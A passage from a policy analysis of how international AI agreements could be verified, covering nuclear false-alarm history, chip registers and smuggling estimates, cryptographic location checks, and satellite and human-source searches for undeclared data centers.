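Lesser alarms are common. A Senate report by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when American warning officers had to confer about whether a sensor reading might be a threat, and only a few of these were escalated.

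On November 9, 1979, screens at the American warning center in Colorado and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live computer system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. In a real attack, the first submarine missiles might have landed within about ten minutes. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

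On June 3, 1980, a chip worth less than a dollar failed in a communications device. The device sent routine test messages that always gave the number of incoming missiles as zero, and the fault began replacing zeros with twos. Displays showed 2 missiles, then 220, and the figures at different headquarters did not match. Bomber crews started their engines. The missiles appeared to be minutes from impact, but the sensors themselves showed no launches, so the officers stood the bombers down. The same fault caused another alert three days later.

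On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning satellite mistakenly detected a missile launch. The Soviet satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle, and that night sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled a missile plume. The system reported one launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had less than half an hour before impact and much less before Soviet leaders would need to know. He reported a false alarm because he thought the Americans would not start a war with five missiles and because he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. Ground radars later showed no missiles. Petrov was right, but his first reason would also have led him to dismiss a real attack if it had been small.

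On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets from the site, and on radar its early flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile, which could have reached Russia in about ten minutes. Norway had notified Moscow weeks before, but the message never reached the radar crews. The alert reached Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes the radar track showed the rocket heading away from Russia, and the alert ended. Historians disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision.

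In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked and the errors came from the computers and cables behind them, so checking the raw sensor data resolved both alarms. In 1983 the raw data itself was misleading, and Petrov had to rely on his judgment until radar data was available. Duplicate sensors would not have helped in 1995, because the rocket was real and the missing information was in a message Norway had already sent.

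### What separates a record from a warning

Test-ban monitors can spend a week checking for xenon with little loss, because the violation is already complete when the first wave from the explosion arrives. Their finding supports enforcement through sanctions, diplomacy or a change in military plans. In October 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after its first test, before the test-ban network had detected xenon. Detecting a test can also give early warning of deployment, because a state usually needs time, and often more tests, to turn a working device into a deployed warhead. The crew of a missile warning center gets an alarm before the harm occurs, but must judge it without waiting for better evidence. Whether a government should launch its own missiles on such a warning is a separate policy question.

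Nuclear tests and missile launches can be detected well for similar reasons. Both release a lot of energy quickly. A nuclear explosion takes about a millionth of a second, and a missile burns tens of tonnes of fuel in a few minutes. Their signatures are stable because they depend on physics, so a relation that seismologists fitted to Soviet tests is still useful decades later. Few harmless events look similar, and specialists have had time to study those that do. Governments have also paid for sensors that do little else. Detection gets worse when any of these conditions weakens. Testing in an underground cavity removes most of the seismic energy, and the designers of the Soviet satellites had not allowed for sunlit clouds that looked like missile launches.

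A large AI training run can use as much energy as a nuclear explosion, but it releases that energy gradually. If each of 10,000 H100s draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a 100-day run uses about 34 gigawatt-hours. That equals the energy of a 29-kiloton explosion, nearly 60 times the test-ban network's detection threshold, but the data center gives it off as a steady 14 megawatts of heat, much like any other data center of that size.

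## Counting AI chips and tracing the missing ones

A verifier who knows where nearly all of a country's AI chips are can estimate how large a run the rest could support.

AI chips suit this kind of accounting. Few companies design them, chiefly Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and production is also concentrated. Manufacturers can give every chip a serial number and a secret digital key, so an inspector can ask to see a particular chip, which is impossible with a gram of plutonium. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) puts the price of one Nvidia H100 at $40,000. At that price, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $400 million, which is hard to spend without leaving records.

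### Chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that verifiers should rely more on tracking chips than on finding secret data centers. They consider a government that has ample money and skill to cheat. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which computers at separate sites work on the same model, so such a government could spread a run over sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each instead of using one enormous building. A verifier would have to find most of those sites. Chips are also more closely tied than data centers to the activity that the agreement limits, and so few factories make them that a verifier knows where to start counting. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centers, and satellites can help to find some of them.

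The weak point in this argument is that chips are much easier to move than buildings. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they use simple tricks such as relabeling shipments as tea or toys, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Tracking therefore works only if the verifier can follow each chip from the factory onward, because finding a chip that has dropped out of the records is as hard as finding the building it sits in.

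### From factory to data center

The count begins with production records. Inspectors at a chip factory can compare the silicon wafers that go in with the working and scrapped chips that come out. Sales and shipping records then show who bought each chip and where it went, and a register of owners keeps that information current. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would require factories, buyers and data centers to register and accept inspections, and would bar buyers from reselling chips without permission. CNAS suggested the smaller step of having companies notify the US Commerce Department whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership.

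Inspectors then compare the records with the machines they can see. The calculation resembles the one that nuclear inspectors use for plutonium:

missing = made + imported − exported − scrapped − counted

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, more than a third of the imports. A gap like this is grounds for investigation, but it doesn't prove diversion, since the chips may be in a warehouse or in transit. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI hardware, says it's possible that none of the 50,000 went to China.

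Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample of the units on a register. If 1% are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the unit in place. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. This figure is nearly the same for a register of 100,000 chips as for one of 10 million, because it depends mainly on the share that is missing. If only 0.1% are missing, 300 checks find a gap just 26% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. A cheat who needs 10,000 chips must take 1% of a stock of one million but only 0.1% of a stock of 10 million, so inspectors need larger samples to catch the same theft as the stock grows.

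Even an honest company's records can have gaps, because chips fail, technicians swap them, and clerks mistype serial numbers. If such errors affect 0.5% of entries, 300 checks at an honest company will find at least one gap 78% of the time. Inspectors therefore cannot infer cheating from a single gap. They have to follow up each one, or take a sample large enough to tell a normal error rate from a suspicious one.

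A sample drawn from the register also cannot reveal chips that nobody entered in it. To catch unregistered chips at a declared site, inspectors should also pick machines on the floor and look them up in the register. They need to prevent an operator from moving the same chips between sites ahead of inspections, for instance by inspecting several sites on the same day.

US prosecutors allege that smugglers shipped servers made by the American company Supermicro to China and then passed inspections with replicas, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels could miss this. A better check would be to switch on the selected chip and have it sign a random number with its secret key, which an empty box cannot do.

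### Location checks built into chips

The same key could let a verifier check a chip's location without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go both ways, a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150 × *t* km of the server. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,900 km from Singapore.

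In practice, signals take longer because light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest owner with a poor connection may fail the test. But a chip in Beijing cannot pass it by replying late. Relaying the message through an accomplice in Singapore doesn't help either, because the message still has to travel to Beijing and back.

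Copying the key would defeat the test, because the server can verify only that the reply came from something that holds the chip's key. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer every query while the chip trained a model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem and think chips probably need better tamper protection before states can rely on such checks. The method has a political advantage over inspections, because it can confirm a chip's general region without exposing its exact address or letting foreigners into the building.

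A cheat could also disconnect the chip. The verifier would then know that it had stopped responding but not where it was, and would have to send an inspector to its last known address. That is still faster than waiting for the next inventory.

Governments have not settled how to introduce these checks. The Trump administration recommended location verification for exported chips in July 2025, but TimesLIVE (2025) reported that neither the method nor the added cost had been worked out. CNAS proposed requiring owners abroad, as a condition of their import license, to use software to prove periodically that their chips were not in China. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some server shipments. Buyers in China know this and search shipments to remove the trackers, according to BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*.

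### What smuggling shows about tracing

The closest thing to a field test of chip tracing is the American ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. It is a hard test because the Chinese government doesn't cooperate and selling the banned chips inside China is legal. Epoch estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

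Indictments and press investigations account for less than half of it. Epoch's list of alleged cases adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. To estimate the rest, it built two models of the same flow and averaged them, giving more weight to the diversion side because the indictments contain specific quantities:

| Model | What goes into it | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
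| Diversion | Alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, discounted for doubtful claims and scaled up for undetected cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | Number of vendors in China multiplied by the chips each sells, scaled up for chips that bypass vendors | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | Weighted average of the two | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The diversion model depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch assumes 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. The allegations cover 282,000 H100e, which would imply a smuggled total of 1.1 million if they were all true and the detection rate were 25%. Epoch's median is about half that because it first discounts the allegations, few of which prosecutors have yet proved in court. The 25% is a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows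 whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the documented total. Epoch counted them separately because the front company in the original Supermicro indictment did not appear to be Megaspeed. But on December 8, 2026, US prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the Supermicro case. Shao allegedly used companies he owned to conceal that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, the Korea Times reports. If Epoch has counted the same servers twice, the documented total could be as low as 171,000 H100e. That would also lower the diversion estimate, but it wouldn't affect the resale model, which uses neither case.

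Earlier estimates are similar. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. The agreement adds less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions about vendors would affect all three.

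Public trade records show routes better than quantities. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese procurement records showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 more, worth $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts that went through companies without credentials. The report also found signs that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Together, the shipments and purchases come to about $15 million, while the original Supermicro indictment alone concerned $2.5 billion in servers. A verifier with only customs and procurement data would have found violations but missed more than 99% of the value.

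### How long the diversions ran

Chip smuggling has become public only after delays that are long compared with a training run. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told Congress that industry sources had said large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. Journalists documented eight networks several months later, in the middle of that year, and the networks kept operating. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the first charges about ten months later, in March 2026, which is enough time for a developer to finish three 100-day runs. C4ADS published its findings on 50 shipments at least eight months after the last shipment and more than two and a half years after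 the first.

Publication dates overstate the detection delay D, because governments may know of a case long before they announce it. Epoch notes that the Commerce Department had blocked shipments to the front company in the Supermicro case well before the indictment. Still, a government can only block future deliveries, not recover chips that have already arrived, and the paper trail usually ends at a shell company.

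Even timely inspections have not always prevented diversion. Epoch describes a broker known as William who ordered 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch still lists the chips as smuggled.

Some of this record reflects weak enforcement more than any limit on tracing. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, while the Commerce Department's bureau for export controls had $55 million a year for enforcement. The US government has since pursued more cases, and in October 2026 it arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to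 China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has also said it will require licenses for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exemption for some American companies. It is too early to tell whether these steps have reduced smuggling.

### How much a prepared state could hide

An agreement would give a state a reason to hide chips before the counting starts. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China agree to locate all existing chips, move them to licensed data centers that each side can audit, and jointly control new production. The project estimates that if China began preparing a year before the deal and both sides acted competently, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project puts the chance that the true figure falls within this range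 at 80%.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the main storyline, the hidden project has 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. Even the low end is twenty times the 10,000-chip cluster used as an example above, although frontier developers will presumably be using far larger clusters by then. Estimating how long a hidden project would need to build something dangerous with these chips requires a separate calculation.

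In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. He explains that most chips sit in data centers too large to hide and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. The 98.5% figure describes a bad case, because the remaining 1.5% is close to the top of the project's range for missing chips. At the bottom of that range, the two governments would find 99.9%.

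The project's range is a share of the world's compute, so it doesn't support Alexander's claim that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of *China's* chips. Epoch's figures imply that China held only about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would then mean hiding an amount equal to roughly 15% of China's own. American auditors might see only about 85% of China's chips, which is a much weaker basis for an agreement.

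The smuggling record suggests even 1.4% may be optimistic. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled compute was 3% of the world's stock, and the part that no public source has documented comes to about 1.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because smuggling went on for at least two years under poor enforcement, and China had no obligation to declare anything. The project's range assumes the United States carries out its side competently. It also depends on what counts as unambiguous evidence, since American intelligence might strongly suspect a larger diversion but be unable to prove it to anyone else.

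### What a register can miss

Chips made before the counting starts are the hardest to trace, and customer records are least useful for the ones that smugglers handled. If all 660,000 H100e in Epoch's median estimate stayed hidden, they would make up 0.3% of the world's compute in *Plan A*'s 2029. That share is within the project's range even if China diverts no more chips. An agreement would probably have to let China declare smuggled chips without penalty, since otherwise China would have a reason to leave them off the register.

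China's own chip production matters less today but could matter more later. Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the chips Nvidia ships, according to an Epoch estimate cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), mainly because China is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. If a quarter of Huawei's output never reached the register, the missing chips would provide less than 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's shipments that year. Only inspectors inside Chinese factories could rule this out. Even factory records that count chips correctly can be wrong about who gets them. CNAS noted in 2025 that the US government was investigating TSMC for making chips for Huawei, even though TSMC's factories are in the best-documented part of the supply chain.

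Location checks would not detect the use of compute rented abroad, because every chip can be where the register lists it while someone in another country uses it. American export rules generally allow this. ServerNews, citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese users will have access to about 1 million H100 equivalents through foreign cloud services in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about a fifth of all the compute available to China now, and the second is about a third of what the institute expects it to have by then. To close the gap, cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identity and ownership and report large jobs.

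The parties also have to define an AI chip. American export controls use performance limits, and Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to stay just within them. China imported nearly $18 billion worth before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Epoch calculates that these chips came to 220,000 H100e, a third of the median estimate for smuggling. A register that used the same limits would have left all of them out. Trade policy also keeps changing which chips are legal to export. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licenses for the more powerful H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. A register for an arms control agreement should therefore include every chip useful for training, whether or not it is legal to export.

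Consumer devices such as phones can safely stay off the register for now. *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander argues that no government could enlist that many in secret, and that the largest decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used AI chips. Small groups of AI chips are harder to exempt, and Scher and Thiergart think that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. If the rules exempted any site with fewer than 1,000 chips, a government could assemble a 10,000-chip cluster from eleven exempt sites.

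## Searching for undeclared data centers

Chips that have dropped out of a register still need a building, electricity and cooling, which a verifier can look for. The search matters most at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if the parties reliably track every new chip from then on, the verifier only has to find sites that hold older ones.

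The largest sites are easy to detect. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. But the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples needs only 10 to 14 megawatts (MW), depending on how much cooling and other equipment the figure includes. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide already draw more than 10 MW.

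### Signatures in order of appearance

A data center starts out looking like any other large building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add a roof and walls. Most of the equipment that distinguishes a data center comes later. The order varies from site to site, but it is roughly this:

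| Signature | What detects it | Harmless sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and foundations | Free satellite images, at 10 m per pixel | Warehouses, factories, housing |
| Substation and power lines | Images at 50 cm per pixel; grid plans | Factories, or a neighbor's substation |
| Rows of backup generators | Images at 50 cm per pixel; air-quality permits | Hospitals, ordinary data centers |
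| Cooling towers and chillers | Images at 30 cm per pixel | Hospitals, large offices, chemical plants |
| Equipment deliveries | Freight and customs records; informants | Warehouses, ordinary data centers |
| Waste heat | Thermal infrared satellites | Cryptocurrency mines, steel and cement works |
| Steady power draw | Utility records | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| Staff | Images of parking lots; job records; interviews | Almost any workplace |

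Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies AI data centers by the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which distinguishes them from warehouses and factories. None of these features is conclusive alone. A building of the right size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three, but it becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100e needs tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant, even though its chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. A building that small with a cooling tower would stand out, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have one. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container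 with ordinary air conditioning.

Heat and power use can show that a finished site is operating, but not what it is used for. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can distinguish details 3.5 m across. The company says a future fleet could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. SatVu also wants to use thermal imaging on blast furnaces and cement kilns, so a warm roof alone doesn't identify a data center. Constant power use day and night rules out most offices and shops, but not cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW.

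The earliest signatures give the most warning but are the least specific. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 8, 2023. An image from February 24, 2025 shows the first AI building structurally complete, and one from June 11 shows it running. An analyst who somehow recognized the cleared land as a future data center would have had 20 months of warning before the first building was in use, compared with three and a half months for one who waited until the building was structurally complete. With 19,000 H100e, the building would then need about 53 days for the 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run used as an example above.

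Converting an existing building skips the early stages of construction, so satellite images would not show a cleared field. In 2024 the AI company xAI turned a former appliance factory in Memphis into a data center called Colossus and, by its own account, had 100,000 H100s running after 122 days.

### From cooling towers to chips

Analysts can estimate how many chips a building holds from the equipment that cools it, since nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch's method begins by identifying the type of cooling unit, counting the units, and measuring the fans. Specifications for hundreds of commercial products then give the heat that each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

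IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. The equipment overhead, about 1.74, accounts for the processors, memory and networking around each AI chip.

A Google building in Omaha is a good check on the first step. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, from which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

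The second step is less certain because no satellite can see which chips are inside. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the Omaha building would support about 191 MW of computing equipment. Google mostly uses chips of its own, but the same building could hold very different amounts of compute with other companies' chips:

| Chip | Power per chip with overhead | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
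| Nvidia H100 | 1.2 kW | 157,000 | 157,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.7 kW | 110,000 | 274,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 kW | 127,000 | 97,000 |

The highest estimate from the same image is nearly three times the lowest. Analysts narrow the range by using sales records to see what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened. This is one reason a chip register and a satellite search work better together.

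Errors in the first step are usually smaller. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, but Epoch estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the real value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

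### Horinger, Ajman and Memphis

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate for a Chinese site. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for up to 286 MW of IT power.

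Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have colored "ghosts", which can appear when a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment while the blades are moving. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026, and they expected the last to open by December.

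Cooling capacity sets only an upper limit on power use. Epoch puts actual use at only 170 MW, because one building was not yet running and a report on the surrounding district suggested that only about 76% of the racks were full. Epoch used Huawei's sales records to infer which chips were inside, and estimated that the site held 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The example run would take about 28 days at the bottom of that range and 7 at the top. If a treaty capped sites at 100,000 H100e, this estimate could not establish whether Horinger complied.

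The Federation of American Scientists' study shows how images can be used to check an owner's claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aircraft showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. An inspectorate could check a government's declarations in the same way.

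According to the study, the prospects for finding a data center from scratch are much worse. The study describes photographic imagery as poorly suited to this because even a huge building may look too generic. Images also can't show what is indoors, and clouds can block the view. An image of the foundations can sometimes show where the racks will go, but only if a satellite takes it before the roof is on.

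None of these sites was hidden. Work at Horinger began with an official ceremony, Huawei published documents about its servers, and a local government announced when the fourth building had passed its completion checks. Epoch finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports and databases. Even the 76% occupancy figure came from a published report. At a secret site, analysts would have to guess how full the racks were, which chips were in them, and perhaps whether the building was a data center. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) describes a Huawei data center in southwestern China that looks like a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge. Its constant low hum is a clue to its purpose, but satellite images don't record sound.

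Open-source work has nonetheless documented much of the world's AI computing capacity. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database included 46% of it, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The rest includes many sites under 100 MW that nobody is concealing, and a verifier would have to check each one.

To search a whole country, analysts would probably first look for recently cleared land in free satellite images, which are taken often but have low resolution, and then buy high-resolution images of the most likely sites. Epoch found Amazon's sites in Mississippi this way, but it had already read that they were in Madison County. Buying high-resolution images of all of China once would cost about $144 million at the lowest price the Federation of American Scientists quotes, about $15 per square kilometer. A government with its own satellites wouldn't pay that price, but its analysts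 would still have to examine 9.6 million square kilometers.

### Two illicit sites among a thousand

A search for undeclared data centers can produce far more false alarms than discoveries, even with a good detection method, because illicit sites are rare. Suppose a verifier has 1,000 candidate sites, of which 2 are illicit, and its screening method flags 95% of illicit sites and 5% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 1.9 illicit sites (2 × 0.95) and about 50 harmless ones (998 × 0.05), so each alarm has a less than 4% chance of being real.

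The verifier could inspect all 52, but few states would accept 50 fruitless inspections. A second signature reduces the number. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the verifier pursues only sites that show both:

| Screen | Illicit sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature | 1.9 | 49.9 | 4% |
| Two independent signatures | 1.8 | 2.5 | 42% |
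| Two signatures, with half of the first screen's false alarms certain to recur | 1.8 | 26.2 | 6% |

With two independent signatures, the verifier has about four sites to investigate instead of 52, but the chance of catching each illicit site falls from 95% to 90%.

The last row shows what happens if the signatures tend to flag the same harmless sites. If half of the harmless sites that pass a power screen are cryptocurrency mines, a thermal image will flag them again, because the hardware that draws steady power also gives off heat. Evidence of AI chip shipments to the site would be a better second signature, because most cryptocurrency mines use other hardware. The best second signature is therefore one that separates data centers from the look-alikes that passed the first screen, and it may well be less accurate overall.

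Smaller sites make the problem worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. With 20,000 candidates, the same 5% error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, not counting those from other buildings with similar air conditioning.

### People, purchases and inspections

Informants can give a verifier the address of an undeclared data center, which saves searching a whole country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. All three layers could start with relatively little preparation, whereas most of the technical layers still need research.

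Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. If each of 200 people who know about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it. With 50 people, the chance is 39%. A state could lower both figures by picking loyal staff and threatening their families.

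Human sources can reveal undeclared sites, as Iran's nuclear program shows. Iran began building a uranium enrichment plant near Natanz around 2001. An exiled opposition group revealed the site in August 2002 but described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. With the help of satellite images they bought, analysts in Washington identified it as an enrichment plant that December. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003, four months before Iran first fed uranium gas into centrifuges there.

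Iran built its second enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain. Iran says work began in the second half of 2007, though satellite images show earlier activity at the site. The American, British and French leaders exposed the plant on September 25, 2009, four days after Iran told the IAEA it was building another one. American officials said they had known about it for years, and that Iran came forward because it had learned the plant was no longer secret. Inspectors found no centrifuges installed when they visited in October, and enrichment began only around the end of 2011.

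Both discoveries came before the plants were working, but enrichment plants take years to build and fill with centrifuges. If a hidden AI cluster in a converted factory took as long to expose as Natanz did, roughly a year and a half, its owners could have finished several training runs. The record also leaves out any plant that nobody has found. Inspectors and foreign intelligence largely missed Iraq's big enrichment program until a defector described it after the 1991 Gulf War.

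Human sources produce false alarms too. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States cited them in its case for the 2003 invasion.

A verifier can also trace purchases of equipment other than chips. A 14 MW site needs transformers, switchgear, generators and cooling equipment, and suppliers keep records of who ordered them. In October 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons program two months later. Centrifuge parts have few other uses, but hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers all buy generators and chillers. Orders for such equipment are therefore more useful for checking a site already under suspicion than for starting a search. Intercepted messages can link an order to its real buyer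 when purchase records name only a shell company.

An alarm from any of these sources has to be followed by an inspection inside the site. In a challenge inspection, one party names a suspicious site and the other must let inspectors in at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no state has requested one. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea, relying partly on American satellite images. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a violation in itself.

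A state that agrees to an inspection may still remove evidence before inspectors reach the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so servers holding 10,000 chips would weigh about 160 tonnes and fill eight large trucks. A well-organized operator could remove them in that time. But the substation, pipes and cooling plant would still be there, and the operator would have to explain why an empty hall has 14 MW of cooling. A verifier can also watch the gates. In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept IAEA inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah while trucks carried enrichment equipment away, but the inspectors chased the trucks and photographed the load.

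### The dispute over hidden sites

People who think hidden data centers can be found point to their size. Frontier developers now use clusters that draw as much power as a city, and few places can supply that. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that American companies are planning gigawatt sites in states like Texas partly because natural gas is abundant there. A verifier can therefore start the search with the power plants and transmission lines that could feed such a site.

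Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centers can be reliably detected down to about 10,000 H100e, provided nobody is hiding them. Their estimate relies on a single project, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognize data centers in satellite images. The software recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed four that drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. But recognizing a data center in a picture of a known location is easier than finding one in a whole country. If the owner conceals the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

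Chip production data can also help estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's records, 15.7 million are traceable to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million untraced chips. This is a weak limit, since a tenth of those could supply a cluster of 100,000 chips.

A state might put such a cluster underground, in a power plant, or on the seabed. It is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centers large enough to train frontier models, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). A fleet of ships laying power cables to the site would also be easy to notice.

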